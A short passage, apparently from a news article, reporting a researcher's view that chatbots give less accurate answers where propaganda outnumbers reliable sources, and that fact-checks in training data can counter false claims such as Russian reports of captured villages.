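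Accurate reporting can reach chatbots by the same routes as propaganda. Morgan Wack, who led the DCWeekly study, told NPR that chatbots give more inaccurate answers on topics where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce, and that including fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve the answers. One good article can therefore do a lot to counter a false claim, but fact-checkers have to know about the claim first, and they are unlikely to write about every village that Russia falsely says it has captured.
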